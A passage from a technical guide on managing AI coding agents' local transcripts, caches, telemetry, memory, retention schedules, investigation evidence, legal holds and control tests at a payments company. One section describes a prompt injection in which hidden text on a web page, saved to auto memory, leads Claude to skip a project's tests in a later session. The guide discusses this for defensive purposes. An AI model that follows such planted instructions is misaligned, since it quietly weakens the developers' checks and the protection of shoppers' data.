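EFS makes sense if the company needs a Covered Model for tasks that involve shops' data and is willing to change its deletion promise. The company would then need a storage account that the agents can't reach and a named person to handle Safety Cases. Temporary ZDR would suit the refund agent better if Anthropic offers it, because it creates no 30-day archive. But Anthropic can withdraw the offer, so the company should keep a tested configuration with an uncovered model ready.

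## Managing transcripts, caches and telemetry on the customer's own systems

The payments company's ZDR agreement doesn't affect the files a coding agent writes on a developer's laptop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default keeps each session's transcript there, unencrypted, for 30 days so the developer can resume the session. After the refund bug, the shopper's name is in that transcript and possibly in several other files, some of which never expire.

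### What the agents write to disk

Claude Code keeps most of its data in the `.claude` folder in the developer's home directory. This table follows the file list Anthropic published in May 2026, with the cleanup rules as of October.

| Path under `~/.claude/` | Contents | Default expiry |
|---|---|---|
| `projects/<project>/<session>.jsonl` | The transcript, one JSON record per line | 30 days |
| `projects/<project>/<session>/` | Subagents' transcripts and very long tool output | 30 days |
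| `file-history/` | Files as they were before Claude changed them | 30 days |
| `paste-cache/`, `image-cache/` | Large pastes and attached images | 30 days |
| `debug/` | Debug logs, if the developer turns debugging on | 30 days |
| `shell-snapshots/` | The shell's environment | End of session, or 30 days after a crash |
| `backups/` | Old copies of `~/.claude.json`, which holds login data and MCP settings | 30 days |
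| `history.jsonl` | Every prompt the developer typed, with its time and project | None |
| `projects/<project>/memory/` | Notes Claude writes for later sessions | None |
| `.credentials.json` | Login credentials | None |

The refund session could put the shopper's name in four of these places. The pasted log lines go into the transcript and the prompt history. If a test prints a long list of payments, Claude Code saves that output in a separate file. If Claude edits a test file that contains the name, Claude Code saves a copy of the old version in `file-history/`.

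Some sessions also have a scratchpad, a folder where Claude saves drafts and intermediate results without asking for permission. Anthropic puts it in the operating system's temporary directory, so a search of `.claude` won't find it.

Codex stores its local data in `~/.codex`, including transcripts, logs, caches and, unless the system keychain holds the login, a credentials file called `auth.json`. Users can limit the history file by size but not by age. When the file exceeds `history.max_bytes`, Codex drops the oldest entries. A size limit can't enforce a 30-day retention period, because with a limit of 100 MiB, a developer who adds 10 MiB a day keeps about ten days of history, while one who adds 1 MiB a day keeps about 100. Setting `persistence = "none"` under `[history]` turns the local history off, but Codex also stores other data locally, including a database, so the company should search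 the whole folder after changing the setting.

Moonshot AI's *Data locations* describes a similar layout for the Kimi Code command-line agent, with session history, login credentials and diagnostic logs under `~/.kimi-code/`. All three products let the user move the folder with an environment variable (`CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, `CODEX_HOME` or `KIMI_CODE_HOME`), so an auditor who checks only the default folder can miss everything in the new one.

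### When Claude Code deletes old files

Claude Code removes expired files in a background sweep that runs at most once per session. Expired transcripts therefore stay on a developer's laptop while the program goes unused, for example during a three-week holiday. Leaving one session open for weeks has much the same effect. A short session may also end before the sweep starts, because Claude Code delays it by at least ten minutes if another session on the same machine ran a sweep in the past 24 hours. Scripted runs that use the `--bare` option skip the sweep.

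The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` changes the 30-day period. Its minimum is 1, and a value of 0 now fails with a validation error. A developer who enters 0 to delete everything immediately may pause deletion instead, because Claude Code pauses the sweep when the settings contain errors and `cleanupPeriodDays` is set explicitly. To stop Claude Code from writing transcripts and prompt history at all, the developer has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`.

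The pause protects files from early deletion. Anthropic explains that before version 2.1.203, the sweep fell back to a 30-day retention period when it couldn't read a settings file, which could delete transcripts the developer had chosen to keep longer. If an administrator sets a valid period in managed settings, the sweep uses that period even when the developer's own settings file is broken.

Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has kept any session that the developer started or most recently continued in the Claude Desktop or Cowork app, regardless of its age. A refund session that began in the terminal could remain indefinitely if the developer last continued it in the desktop app. Setting `cleanupPeriodDays` in managed settings ends this exemption. A developer without managed settings can use `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays` instead.

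Resuming an old session may also restart its retention period if the sweep uses the file's last-modified date. The company can test this by resuming a session shortly before it expires.

Archiving a thread is not a safe substitute for deleting it. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes threads that a user can resume later, which requires a stored copy somewhere. The company should assume that an archived thread is still on disk until a search shows otherwise.

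A developer can delete one project's data at once with `claude purge` (`claude project purge` before version 2.1.288), which shows what it will remove and asks for confirmation. It deletes the project's transcripts, memory, file snapshots, debug logs and lines in the prompt history. It leaves shell snapshots, configuration backups, the scratchpad and heap snapshots, which are dumps of the program's memory created with the `/heapdump` command. Heap snapshots contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held, and the sweep doesn't delete them either.

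### What goes to the vendor

Claude Code sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error reports to Sentry, an error-logging service. Anthropic says the metrics contain no code or file paths, but its documentation doesn't include the same assurance about the error reports. A company that handles shoppers' data should turn off the error reports unless it gets that assurance in writing.

| Data sent to the vendor | What it can contain | How to turn it off |
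|---|---|---|
| Claude Code metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code error reports | Details of operational errors | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` |
| Claude Code `/feedback` | The whole conversation, including code | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND=1` |
| Transcript shared after a survey | The transcript, subagents' transcripts and raw session log | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY=1` |
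| Codex metrics | Anonymous usage and health data, without the commands themselves | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Codex feedback | Whatever the developer submits | `enabled = false` under `[feedback]` |

A developer who uses `/feedback` can also have Claude Code open an issue in a public GitHub repository, where anyone could read it. When a developer agrees to share a transcript after a survey, Claude Code removes text that matches known key and token patterns before the upload but sends source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months. A developer using a personal account could see the request to share a transcript even though the company has zero data retention (ZDR).

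The defaults depend on where the company buys the model. As of May 2026, metrics, error reports and `/feedback` were off by default for Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, but session surveys stayed on.

### What goes to the company's own collector

Claude Code and Codex can also export records through OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending operational data to a server the customer chooses. The export is off by default in both. An administrator may want it for security monitoring, but that server then becomes another store of session data from all 40 laptops.

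With no content settings on, Claude Code's export contains the length of each prompt, the names of built-in tools, timings, sizes and the email address of a developer who signed in with a Claude account. Separate settings add the content:

| Setting | What it adds to the export |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` | The text of prompts and, unless the administrator blocks them separately, Claude's replies |
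| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | Full shell commands, file paths, web addresses and other tool arguments |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` | File contents and tool output, if tracing is on |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The full conversation history sent with each model call |

An administrator who wants to log prompts but not replies has to set `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES=0`, because the prompt setting otherwise controls both. The prompt text appears in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that deletes only the first would leave the shopper's name in the second.

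Shell commands can contain customer data too. If Claude searches a log with `grep "Maria Keller" refunds.log`, the tool-details setting exports the name even when prompt logging is off.

Raw API logging produces the most copies, because it records the shopper's name again in each of the 31 model calls made during the bug fix. If it is set to `1`, Claude Code cuts each request off at 60 KB by default. If it is set to `file:` followed by a folder name, Claude Code writes each full request to that folder on the laptop, and the company then has to clean up the folder. A repository's settings can't turn this logging on, but a developer's own settings can.

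Codex redacts prompts in its export unless someone sets `log_user_prompt = true`, but its record of each tool result includes a snippet of the output. If the agent prints the refund log, the collector may receive the shopper's name even though the prompts are redacted. The two products therefore need different filters. Codex can also run a notification program after each turn, passing it the user's messages and the agent's last reply. A script that posts those notifications to a team chat would create more copies.

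Claude Cowork has its own telemetry export. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says it covers user prompts, API requests, tool usage and errors. Administrators configure it separately from Claude Code's, so turning off prompt logging in Claude Code has no effect on Cowork.

### Resuming work and keeping memory

Deleting transcripts quickly limits how long developers can resume a session or return to an earlier point in it. Deleting the file snapshots also prevents them from restoring old versions of files. Some developers value this history enough to effectively turn off expiry. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts and recommended setting `cleanupPeriodDays` to 99999, which delays deletion by 274 years. On a laptop that holds customer data, the administrator has to prevent developers from extending retention this way.

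A week is a reasonable period for the payments company, because few bug fixes should need an older session. If a fix takes longer, the developer can write a short summary without shoppers' details in the issue and start a new session from that summary.

Memory lasts longer than transcripts. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two forms: `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain instructions that people write, and *auto memory*, which contains notes that Claude writes from corrections and preferences, such as which command builds the project. Auto memory is on by default, and its first 200 lines or 25 KB load at the start of every session. The cleanup sweep doesn't delete these notes, so if Claude records a shopper's name while noting how it fixed the refund bug, the name can outlast the transcript by years.

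Memory can also carry a prompt injection into later sessions. Suppose the package's web page contains hidden text claiming that this project's refund tests are unreliable and that Claude should skip them. Claude reads the page on day 0 and saves the claim to memory as a note about the project. On day 45, Claude loads the note in a new session and may skip the tests, although the developer never visited the page. An investigator can find the note but not the transcript that would show where it came from, because Claude Code deleted the transcript on day 30.

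This attack can fail at several points. Claude may recognize the hostile text or decide not to save it. It may also ignore a saved note later, because it treats memory as context rather than enforced configuration. The sandbox and permission rules apply whatever the memory contains, but they won't help if following the note only requires something Claude is allowed to do, such as leaving out a test.

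`CLAUDE.md` is easier to protect when it is in the repository, because a second developer can review each change in a pull request. Codex automatically loads an equivalent file, `AGENTS.md`. OpenAI suggests that when Codex makes the same mistake twice, the user should ask it for a retrospective and update `AGENTS.md`. This is useful, but if Codex read a hostile page during the session, the retrospective could repeat the attacker's instruction, so reviewers should ask where each new rule came from. Codex also reads a personal `AGENTS.md` in `~/.codex`, and changes to that file don't go through pull requests.

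The payments company should turn off auto memory and put useful project knowledge in `CLAUDE.md`. A person will then have to record lessons Claude could have saved itself, but somebody will have read every instruction that carries over. Turning auto memory off stops Claude from reading or writing the notes but may not delete existing ones, so the company should remove those separately.

### How long the last copy survives

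Suppose Claude Code writes a transcript on day 0 and deletes it on day 30. If a backup program copies the file earlier on day 30 and keeps the backup for 90 days, the shopper's name stays in the backup until day 120.

Retention periods add up because a program can copy a file on the day the file is due to be deleted. If the copies in a chain are kept for *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ days, the last one can remain until *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ days after the first was made. The company's real retention period is the largest such sum across all its chains of copies.

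Under its promise to the shops, the company counts days from when it receives a record. In the table below, the record arrives on day 0 and a developer pastes it into a prompt on day 5. The company has kept Claude Code's 30-day default and backs up its laptops every night. It also exports prompts to a collector that keeps them for 60 days.

| Chain of copies | Calculation | Last copy deleted |
|---|---|---|
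| Transcript | 5 + 30 | Day 35 |
| Transcript, with no launch for 14 days after it expires | 5 + 30 + 14 | Day 49 |
| Transcript, then a 90-day backup | 5 + 30 + 90 | Day 125 |
| Collector, then a 90-day backup | 5 + 60 + 90 | Day 155 |
| Prompt history | No expiry | Never, unless someone deletes it |

All five chains exceed the promised 30-day limit. Shortening the transcript retention period to seven days would only reduce how long the transcript's backup lasts from 125 days to 102. Excluding transcripts from backups as well would shorten that chain to 12 days, but the prompt history would still contain the pasted lines.

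The settings also have to work for a record that a developer pastes late. If the live system keeps records for 20 days, a developer could paste one on day 20, and a seven-day transcript would last until day 27. That leaves three days for a late sweep and no time for a backup. If the developer's laptop were switched off during a two-week holiday, the cleanup program could not run and the promise would be broken again. Replacing shoppers' names with placeholders before log lines enter a prompt is therefore more dependable than any expiry setting.

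If an engineer restores a laptop from a backup on day 100, the old transcript returns with it. The next sweep may delete the file, but if the restore gave it a new date, Claude Code could keep it for another full retention period and the nightly backup could copy it again. After any restore, someone should delete expired agent data before the next backup runs.

### Setting up the laptops

The company can apply the controls in this order:

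1. Find the stores. Check the default folders, any locations set by environment variables, the temporary directory and the collector. Include exports that developers made themselves, such as transcripts they converted into documents.

2. Turn off whatever nobody needs. For this company, that includes auto memory, error reports, feedback and routine debug logging. If Codex users don't need old sessions, turn off its history as well.

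3. Encrypt the disks. Claude Code relies on file permissions and doesn't encrypt transcripts itself. Full-disk encryption protects a lost laptop that is switched off, but not files from a program running under the developer's account.

4. Restrict access. tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, shows a transcript that only its owner could read. The agent's commands normally run as that same owner, so the sandbox still has to hide the home directory. Only a few named people should be able to search the collector.

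5. Set expiry periods. Use managed settings for Claude Code, plus a daily job for stores that its sweep doesn't cover. The job can delete the prompt history once a week, which costs the developer only the recall of old prompts. It should also remove heap snapshots and old Codex files, and it should run when a laptop starts up after a missed day.

6. Exclude the agents' data folders from backups, or shorten the backup period until the whole chain fits the promise. An exclusion affects only future backups, so the company must also delete the existing ones or wait for them to expire. Settings worth keeping can go in version control instead.

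7. Check that the data has gone, including from backups and the collector.

These managed settings cover part of the work for Claude Code. The address is invented.

```json
{
  "cleanupPeriodDays": 7,
  "autoMemoryEnabled": false,
  "env": {
    "DISABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING": "1",
    "DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND": "1",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
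    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "http/protobuf",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "https://telemetry.pay.example",
    "OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS": "0"
  }
}
```

The two telemetry variables control different data. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops the metrics sent to Anthropic and turns off the session surveys. `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` turns on the export to the company's collector. If the collector's address is set in managed settings, Claude Code discards any other export address a developer has set, so developers can't send the records elsewhere.

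### Verifying deletion

The export lets the company check the cleanup centrally. After each sweep, Claude Code sends a `retention_sweep` event with the period it used and the number of transcripts it deleted. The administrator should look for events whose `result` is `skipped`, whose `period_days` is not 7, or whose `files_past_cutoff` is above zero. A `files_past_cutoff` above zero usually means that Claude Code failed to delete some expired files. Claude Code counts a failure to remove a whole folder under `error_count` instead, so some files may remain even when `files_past_cutoff` is zero.

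The company should also compare the events with its list of laptops, because a missing event raises no alarm by itself. If 34 of 40 laptops report a sweep in a given week, the other six may belong to people on holiday or have a broken configuration.

A direct test covers stores that the sweep doesn't. A developer starts a session, pastes an invented customer name, `ZQTESTSHOPPER4471`, into a prompt, and has Claude write it to a file, edit that file and print its contents. The same day, an administrator searches the laptop, the collector and the latest backup for the name. Every store where it appears needs to be on the company's list. The name contains only plain letters and digits because JSON can encode other characters differently, which could cause the search to miss matches. The search won't find text inside images or compressed files, so the administrator has to inspect those separately.

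The administrator repeats the search after the expiry period, once Claude Code and the daily job have had time to run, and again after the last backup should have expired. To check the backup, he should restore a copy to an isolated machine and search it there, because the backup program's list of files may not show what they contain. If the search still finds the invented name, real shoppers' names could remain too.

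## Keeping evidence for investigations within retention limits

The payments company keeps transcripts on its laptops for seven days and has ZDR at Anthropic, so it will no longer have the agent's conversation when a shop complains on day 45. It can still answer most of an investigator's questions if it has kept small event records that contain no shoppers' data.

### Six questions and the records that answer them

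| Question | Least revealing record that answers it | What the record can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the agent? | Session ID, staff number, start time | The prompt |
| Which version and policy applied? | Harness version, model name, hash of the settings file | The settings, if version control holds them |
| What did it access? | Repository and commit; the broker's entry for each request | The replies |
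| Which credential did it use? | The credential's ID, scope and expiry time | The secret |
| What left? | Host, account if visible, bytes sent, the proxy's decision | The body of the request |
| What changed? | Commit IDs and approval records | File contents, which Git already holds |

For the refund bug, the log might contain these three entries:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T14:02:10Z", "event": "session_start", "session": "s-8841", "staff": "dev-17", "harness": "2.1.288", "model": "claude-opus-5-5", "policy_sha256": "41be..."}
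{"time": "2026-10-07T14:05:12Z", "event": "broker_request", "session": "s-8841", "credential": "tok-5530", "operation": "GET refund-errors", "shop": 212, "decision": "allowed"}
{"time": "2026-10-07T14:07:48Z", "event": "egress", "session": "s-8841", "host": "docs.cards.example", "bytes_sent": 48210, "decision": "allowed"}
```

On day 45, an investigator could see that a session read shop 212's refund errors and, less than three minutes later, sent 48 KB to a documentation site. Reading documentation rarely requires sending more than a few kilobytes, so the transfer is suspicious. The entries don't prove that the 48 KB included the refund records, and only the transcript could show why the agent sent the data.

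The broker and the proxy should work out the session ID from the connection, because a compromised agent could supply a false one. They should also write to a log store that the agent can't reach. If the harness logs shell commands, it should record the program's name but not its arguments, which may include a shopper's name.

### Transcripts, redaction, metadata and hashes

A full transcript lets investigators answer the most questions but does the most harm if it leaks. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any program running under the developer's account can normally edit the file. A program outside the sandbox can send a hash of the transcript to the log store when the session ends. If the hash still matches later, nobody has changed the file since the session ended.

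Redacting a transcript makes it safer to keep, but nobody can be sure how much safer. Redaction programs mostly search for patterns, such as the prefix of a cloud key or the format of a card number. They can miss a database password that is an ordinary word, or a shopper's name that is also a street name. They can also miss a recognizable key if the agent has encoded it, split it across two lines or captured it in a screenshot. If a month's transcripts contain 2,000 sensitive values and the program catches 99% of them, 20 remain in unknown places.

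Redaction can destroy evidence too. A filter that removes every long, random-looking string might delete the encoded text that would have shown what an attacker took. Replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as `SECRET-1`, at least lets investigators see where the same value reappears. The company should still keep redacted transcripts for the same short period as full ones.

Event metadata contains much less, but the staff number still shows when a developer worked and on what, so the company needs a reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

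A hash can show that two values match without storing either one. Although a good hash function can't be reversed, anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. Suppose a log contains the hash of a 16-digit card number, and a support record shows the first six digits and the last four. The six missing digits have a million possible combinations, but the card number's check digit rules out nine in ten. That leaves 100,000 guesses, which a laptop can test in under a second. A hashed email address is even easier to identify for someone who has the shop's list of 4,000 customers.

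A *keyed hash*, such as HMAC, mixes in a secret key, so an attacker who steals only the log can't test guesses at the original values. The company has to store the key away from the log, because anyone with both can test guesses. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires keyed hashes when a company uses hashing to protect stored card numbers.

The payments company should leave shopper-level values out of its event log, hashed or not, since the shop number and session ID are enough to begin an investigation. If it must trace individual shoppers, it can hash their values with a new key each day and destroy each key after ten days. If the live system deletes records on day 20, a hash made that day becomes impossible to match by day 30. The refund approval record described earlier also needs a keyed hash because, although a list of 312 refunds is hard to guess, a list with one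 refund may not be.

### Short periods for content, longer ones for events

The company can keep content for seven days and event records for 180 days. Shoppers typically have about 120 days to dispute a card payment, so this leaves roughly two months to investigate a late complaint. A company with different customers would choose a different period, but it should be able to justify it.

Seven days of retention is enough only if the system saves important transcripts before they expire. An alert should copy the session's transcript, including its subagents' transcripts and long tool outputs, to a separate evidence store. Useful triggers include an unusually large transfer, a refused connection just after the agent read an outside page, and a credential used outside its session. An alert on the 48 KB transfer would have saved the transcript on the day of the transfer. If the company sets its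 threshold at 100 KB, a transfer of that size won't trigger an alert, and the transcript will expire long before the shop complains.

Each exception needs its own record with a case number, the reason, the sessions copied, the person who approved it and the next review date. The company should copy only the sessions involved, because pausing deletion on all 40 laptops would keep thousands of unrelated conversations. Someone other than the investigator should approve each extension, so that the company doesn't keep evidence from closed cases by default.

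The company also has to change its deletion promise to the shops, since a saved transcript may contain payment references even if placeholders have replaced the shoppers' names. The contract could let the company keep material it needs to investigate a security incident or is legally required to preserve. The company needs this clause before the first incident, when the shops have no particular reason to suspect it of hiding something.

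### What security software on the host can't see

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches the programs on each machine and reports suspicious behaviour. EDR software running on the host can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine, as Claude Cowork's corporate customers found. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this limitation early with customers' security teams.

Exported logs fill only part of the gap because they arrive late. The attacker in the earlier example could use an over-broad token to copy two million shopper records in 400 seconds. If the company collects logs once an hour, the theft could end more than 50 minutes before anyone sees the first entry.

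Exports may also contain less than investigators expect. According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, current versions of Claude Desktop leave prompts, replies and tool inputs out of Cowork's telemetry by default, while some older versions include them. The metadata always includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect. An administrator should check which version each laptop runs before relying on the export or assuming it is free of content.

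For the nightly jobs, the company can install a monitoring program in the virtual machine's image. This restores a live view of processes and files, though an attacker who takes full control of the virtual machine could disable the program or feed it false data. The broker and the proxy are outside the virtual machine, so their records would survive. Both should send events to the log store as they happen. If the log store stops responding, the nightly job should stop, since nobody is watching it run.

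### Compliance exports from the providers

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer exports for audits and legal discovery. They differ greatly in how long they keep the data.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions included | Claude Code on users' machines, with a Claude Enterprise login | Codex with a ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu login |
| Sessions left out | API-key logins, other companies' clouds, Claude Code cloud sessions, sessions under ZDR | API-key logins |
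| Content | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of tool results | Prompts and replies, with user, time and model |
| Period | Six years, unless the customer has set a finite period; 30 days by default under HIPAA readiness | Up to 30 days |

OpenAI's *Governance* gives a 30-day retention period for Codex records. OpenAI usually delivers compliance logs within minutes, as files that can't be altered. A customer that wants to keep the records longer has to download them before the 30 days end and then manage its own copy.

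Anthropic's servers record each conversation for export as the requests arrive, so a developer can't edit the record. But Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* notes that credentials and personal data in the transcripts aren't masked. The transcripts also show only what Claude was asked and what it returned. If Claude runs a script that deletes files without printing anything, the export contains the command that started the script but not the deletions.

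Even these transcripts don't show which policy applied, because they leave out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the configuration of MCP servers. The export also cuts each tool input and result to 10,000 bytes by default. An investigator can raise this limit to about 1 MiB, and should do so when looking for a hostile instruction near the end of a long web page.

The export omits the payments company's ordinary sessions, because ZDR excludes them, and its nightly jobs, because they use an API key. If somebody requests an ordinary session by its ID, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error that it gives for a session that never existed, has expired or belongs to another organization, so the error isn't evidence that no session took place. The company gets the privacy it wanted from ZDR, but it must itself collect all the evidence of what its agents did.

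The six-year default matters for the second Claude Enterprise organization that the company may create for Covered Models, because that organization has no ZDR. If the company turns on the Compliance API there, an administrator should set a shorter retention period, which can be as short as 30 days. The period must apply to chats or to all data, because a period for projects or artifacts doesn't affect these transcripts.

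The administrator should choose the retention period before anyone starts work. When a customer changes it, the export immediately stops returning older sessions, but Anthropic keeps each message for the period in effect when it captured the message. Shortening the period from six years to 30 days would therefore hide old transcripts from the customer without necessarily deleting them. The company should ask Anthropic in writing what happens to those copies.

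Anthropic doesn't capture local sessions or activity events while the Compliance API is off, and can't recover them after the customer turns it on. It keeps activity events, which record administrators' and members' actions, for six years, whatever retention period the customer sets.

These terms change. According to an earlier version of its retention page, Anthropic kept cloud-based Cowork transcripts for six years unless a user deleted them, and captured no local sessions from organizations with HIPAA readiness. It now sets no default retention period for those transcripts and keeps some local sessions from those organizations for 30 days.

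### When the law requires deletion or preservation

The *storage limitation* rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a specific number of days. If it applies to the payments company, the company can justify keeping selected evidence for an open investigation, but not a six-year archive kept merely because six years is a vendor's default. People's right to have their data erased also has exceptions, including one for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim.

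The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

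Under the AI Act, an agent that fixes refund code is very unlikely to be high-risk, but a system that decides whether a shopper is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments probably would be. For that system, the company could meet both laws by keeping records of the required events for six months and deleting unnecessary personal details sooner. The Act doesn't necessarily require it to keep every prompt.

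A preservation order can override a company's ordinary deletion promises, as happened with OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's output logs. In January, the magistrate judge refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. On May 13, the judge's *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

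At a hearing on May 27, the court clarified the order's scope. In a brief, OpenAI (2025) described the order as covering ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro conversations and API data. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) also listed ChatGPT Team, and said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used ZDR endpoints.

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI replied in its brief that nobody had produced evidence of this, and that it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample. It added that API customers couldn't delete individual logs, so the argument about hiding evidence made no sense for them. The order still covered API data. On June 26, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reported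 that the district judge had also refused to lift the order, calling the publishers' theory a "permissible inference".

OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve data lasted 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended it as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named websites, wherever those requests came from.

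In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing limited user data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because logs from mid-April were reaching their 30-day deletion date when the court order to preserve data arrived. An API customer without zero data retention (ZDR) that had promised its own clients deletion within 30 days could therefore have been unable to keep that promise, even if it had no part in the lawsuit.

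A company may also have to hand over data it preserves. In a separate dispute in the same case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it removed or masked identifying details first and restricted what the newspaper could copy.

The payments company could face a similar duty in its own lawsuit, even without a court order. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalize a party that should have expected a lawsuit but lost electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. If a shop threatens to sue over leaked refund records, the company should immediately copy the relevant sessions before the seven-day cleanup deletes them. The company can more easily argue for a narrow hold if it can find records by session and shop. If it keeps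 all its records in one undivided archive, it may have to preserve the whole archive.

A US order to keep data doesn't automatically make keeping it lawful under European law. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so the company would need another basis for keeping European data, such as the exception for legal claims. A lawyer should decide this for each case and record the reason.

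### The payments company's retention schedule

This schedule assumes that the company has ZDR and has added the incident and legal exceptions to its contracts. The longer periods include time in backups.

| Record | Purpose | Fields | Period | Access | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop transcripts | Resume work; explain an agent's actions | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results, with placeholders for names | 7 days; no backups | The developer; security team for an open case | Search for a planted name on day 10 |
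| Nightly job transcripts | Explain an unattended agent's actions | Same | 7 days in the log store; no backups | Security team | Same search in the log store |
| Session events | Show who ran which version under which policy | Session, staff number, times, harness, model, policy hash | 180 days, plus 30 in backups | Security team, read-only | No entry over 180 days old, or over 210 in a restored backup |
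| Broker and network events | Show access, credential use and outbound transfers | Session, credential ID, operation, shop number, host, bytes, decision | 180 days, plus 30 in backups | Security team, read-only | Same |
| Change approvals | Show who authorized a release or payment | Commit or package ID, approver, refund count and total, keyed list hash | 180 days, plus 30 in backups; longer if accounting rules require it | Security team and payments lead | Same, allowing for accounting records |
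| Incident evidence | Investigate one case | Copies of the affected transcripts and events | Review every 30 days; delete within 30 days of closing the case | Named investigators | Search the evidence store and backups for the closed case number |
| Legal hold | Preserve evidence for a lawsuit or obey an order | Only what the lawyer's notice covers | Until the lawyer releases it in writing | Lawyers and named investigators | Confirm that the released copies have gone |
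| Anthropic activity events, if turned on | Show administrators' and members' actions | Events without prompts or replies | Six years, set by Anthropic | Security team | None the company can run; save the current terms |

If the company turns on the Compliance API in the second organization, that organization needs one more row for the transcripts that Anthropic captures for 30 days. Shops' data shouldn't enter those sessions. The security team can check this each month by searching the exported transcripts for strings in the format of the company's payment references.

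## Testing the controls and responding when one fails

A control can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if an update switches off a sandbox, developers see little difference. The payments company can find such failures by attempting forbidden actions with disposable data.

### Five tests with harmless markers

A marker is something the company creates for a test, such as an invented name or a key to an empty account. If the control fails, the company loses only the marker.

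| Marker | Test | Expected result | Where to look for it | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file | A shell command and Claude's Read tool each try to open `~/canary.txt` | Both fail | Harness log; transcript without the file's text | The file doesn't exist, or the model declines to try |
| Decoy credential | A script in the sandbox looks for a key to an empty account and tries to sign in | It finds no key | The account's sign-in log | Nobody would have received the alert |
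| Refused destination | A script contacts the company's own test server, which is not on the allowlist | The proxy refuses | Proxy log; no entry on the test server or its name server | The test server was down |
| Protected branch | The agent's identity pushes an empty commit to the main branch | The code host refuses | The code host's reply and log | The login had expired, so any push would have failed |
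| Expired transcript | An administrator searches for an invented name on day 10 | No match | Search results and the cleanup event | The search missed a folder, or the name was never there |

If a tester asks the agent to read a forbidden file and the model declines, the file rule hasn't been tested. The tester should therefore try to read the file with a plain script, run in the same sandbox and under the same account as the agent. Testing the Read tool still requires a prompt, because only the model can call it, and if the model refuses, the result is inconclusive.

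Each test also needs a matching action that should succeed. The script should read a permitted file, reach a permitted host and push to the agent's working branch, and a search on day 0 should find the invented name. Without these checks, a sandbox with no network would pass the destination test. Someone outside the sandbox should also use the decoy key once and confirm that the security team receives an alert. The decoy can then stay in place to catch real intruders.

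A test that only checks whether one unlisted server is refused can miss data leaving through a permitted host. Claude Cowork would have passed that test while its files were leaving through `api.anthropic.com`. The company should also have the nightly job's virtual machine try to upload a harmless file to Anthropic with a key from a separate test account. The proxy should reject that key.

The branch test has to use the real repository, since a copy may have different rules. An empty commit changes no code, though it could start a build if the push succeeds. The tester should also use the agent's identity to try to approve a pull request opened under that same identity.

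The tester should take each result from the component that enforces the rule, such as the proxy, not from the agent's summary. If the expected log entry is missing, the result is inconclusive even if the action failed.

### When to repeat the tests

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends evaluating agents as their tools, models and access to resources change. For the payments company, four kinds of change matter:

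- A new model may try routes that the old one didn't, so the company should repeat the tests that use prompts.
- A new version of the harness can change defaults or the order in which it applies rules, so all five tests need to run again.
- A new tool, such as an MCP server, may run outside the sandbox. The company should repeat the file and destination tests through that tool.
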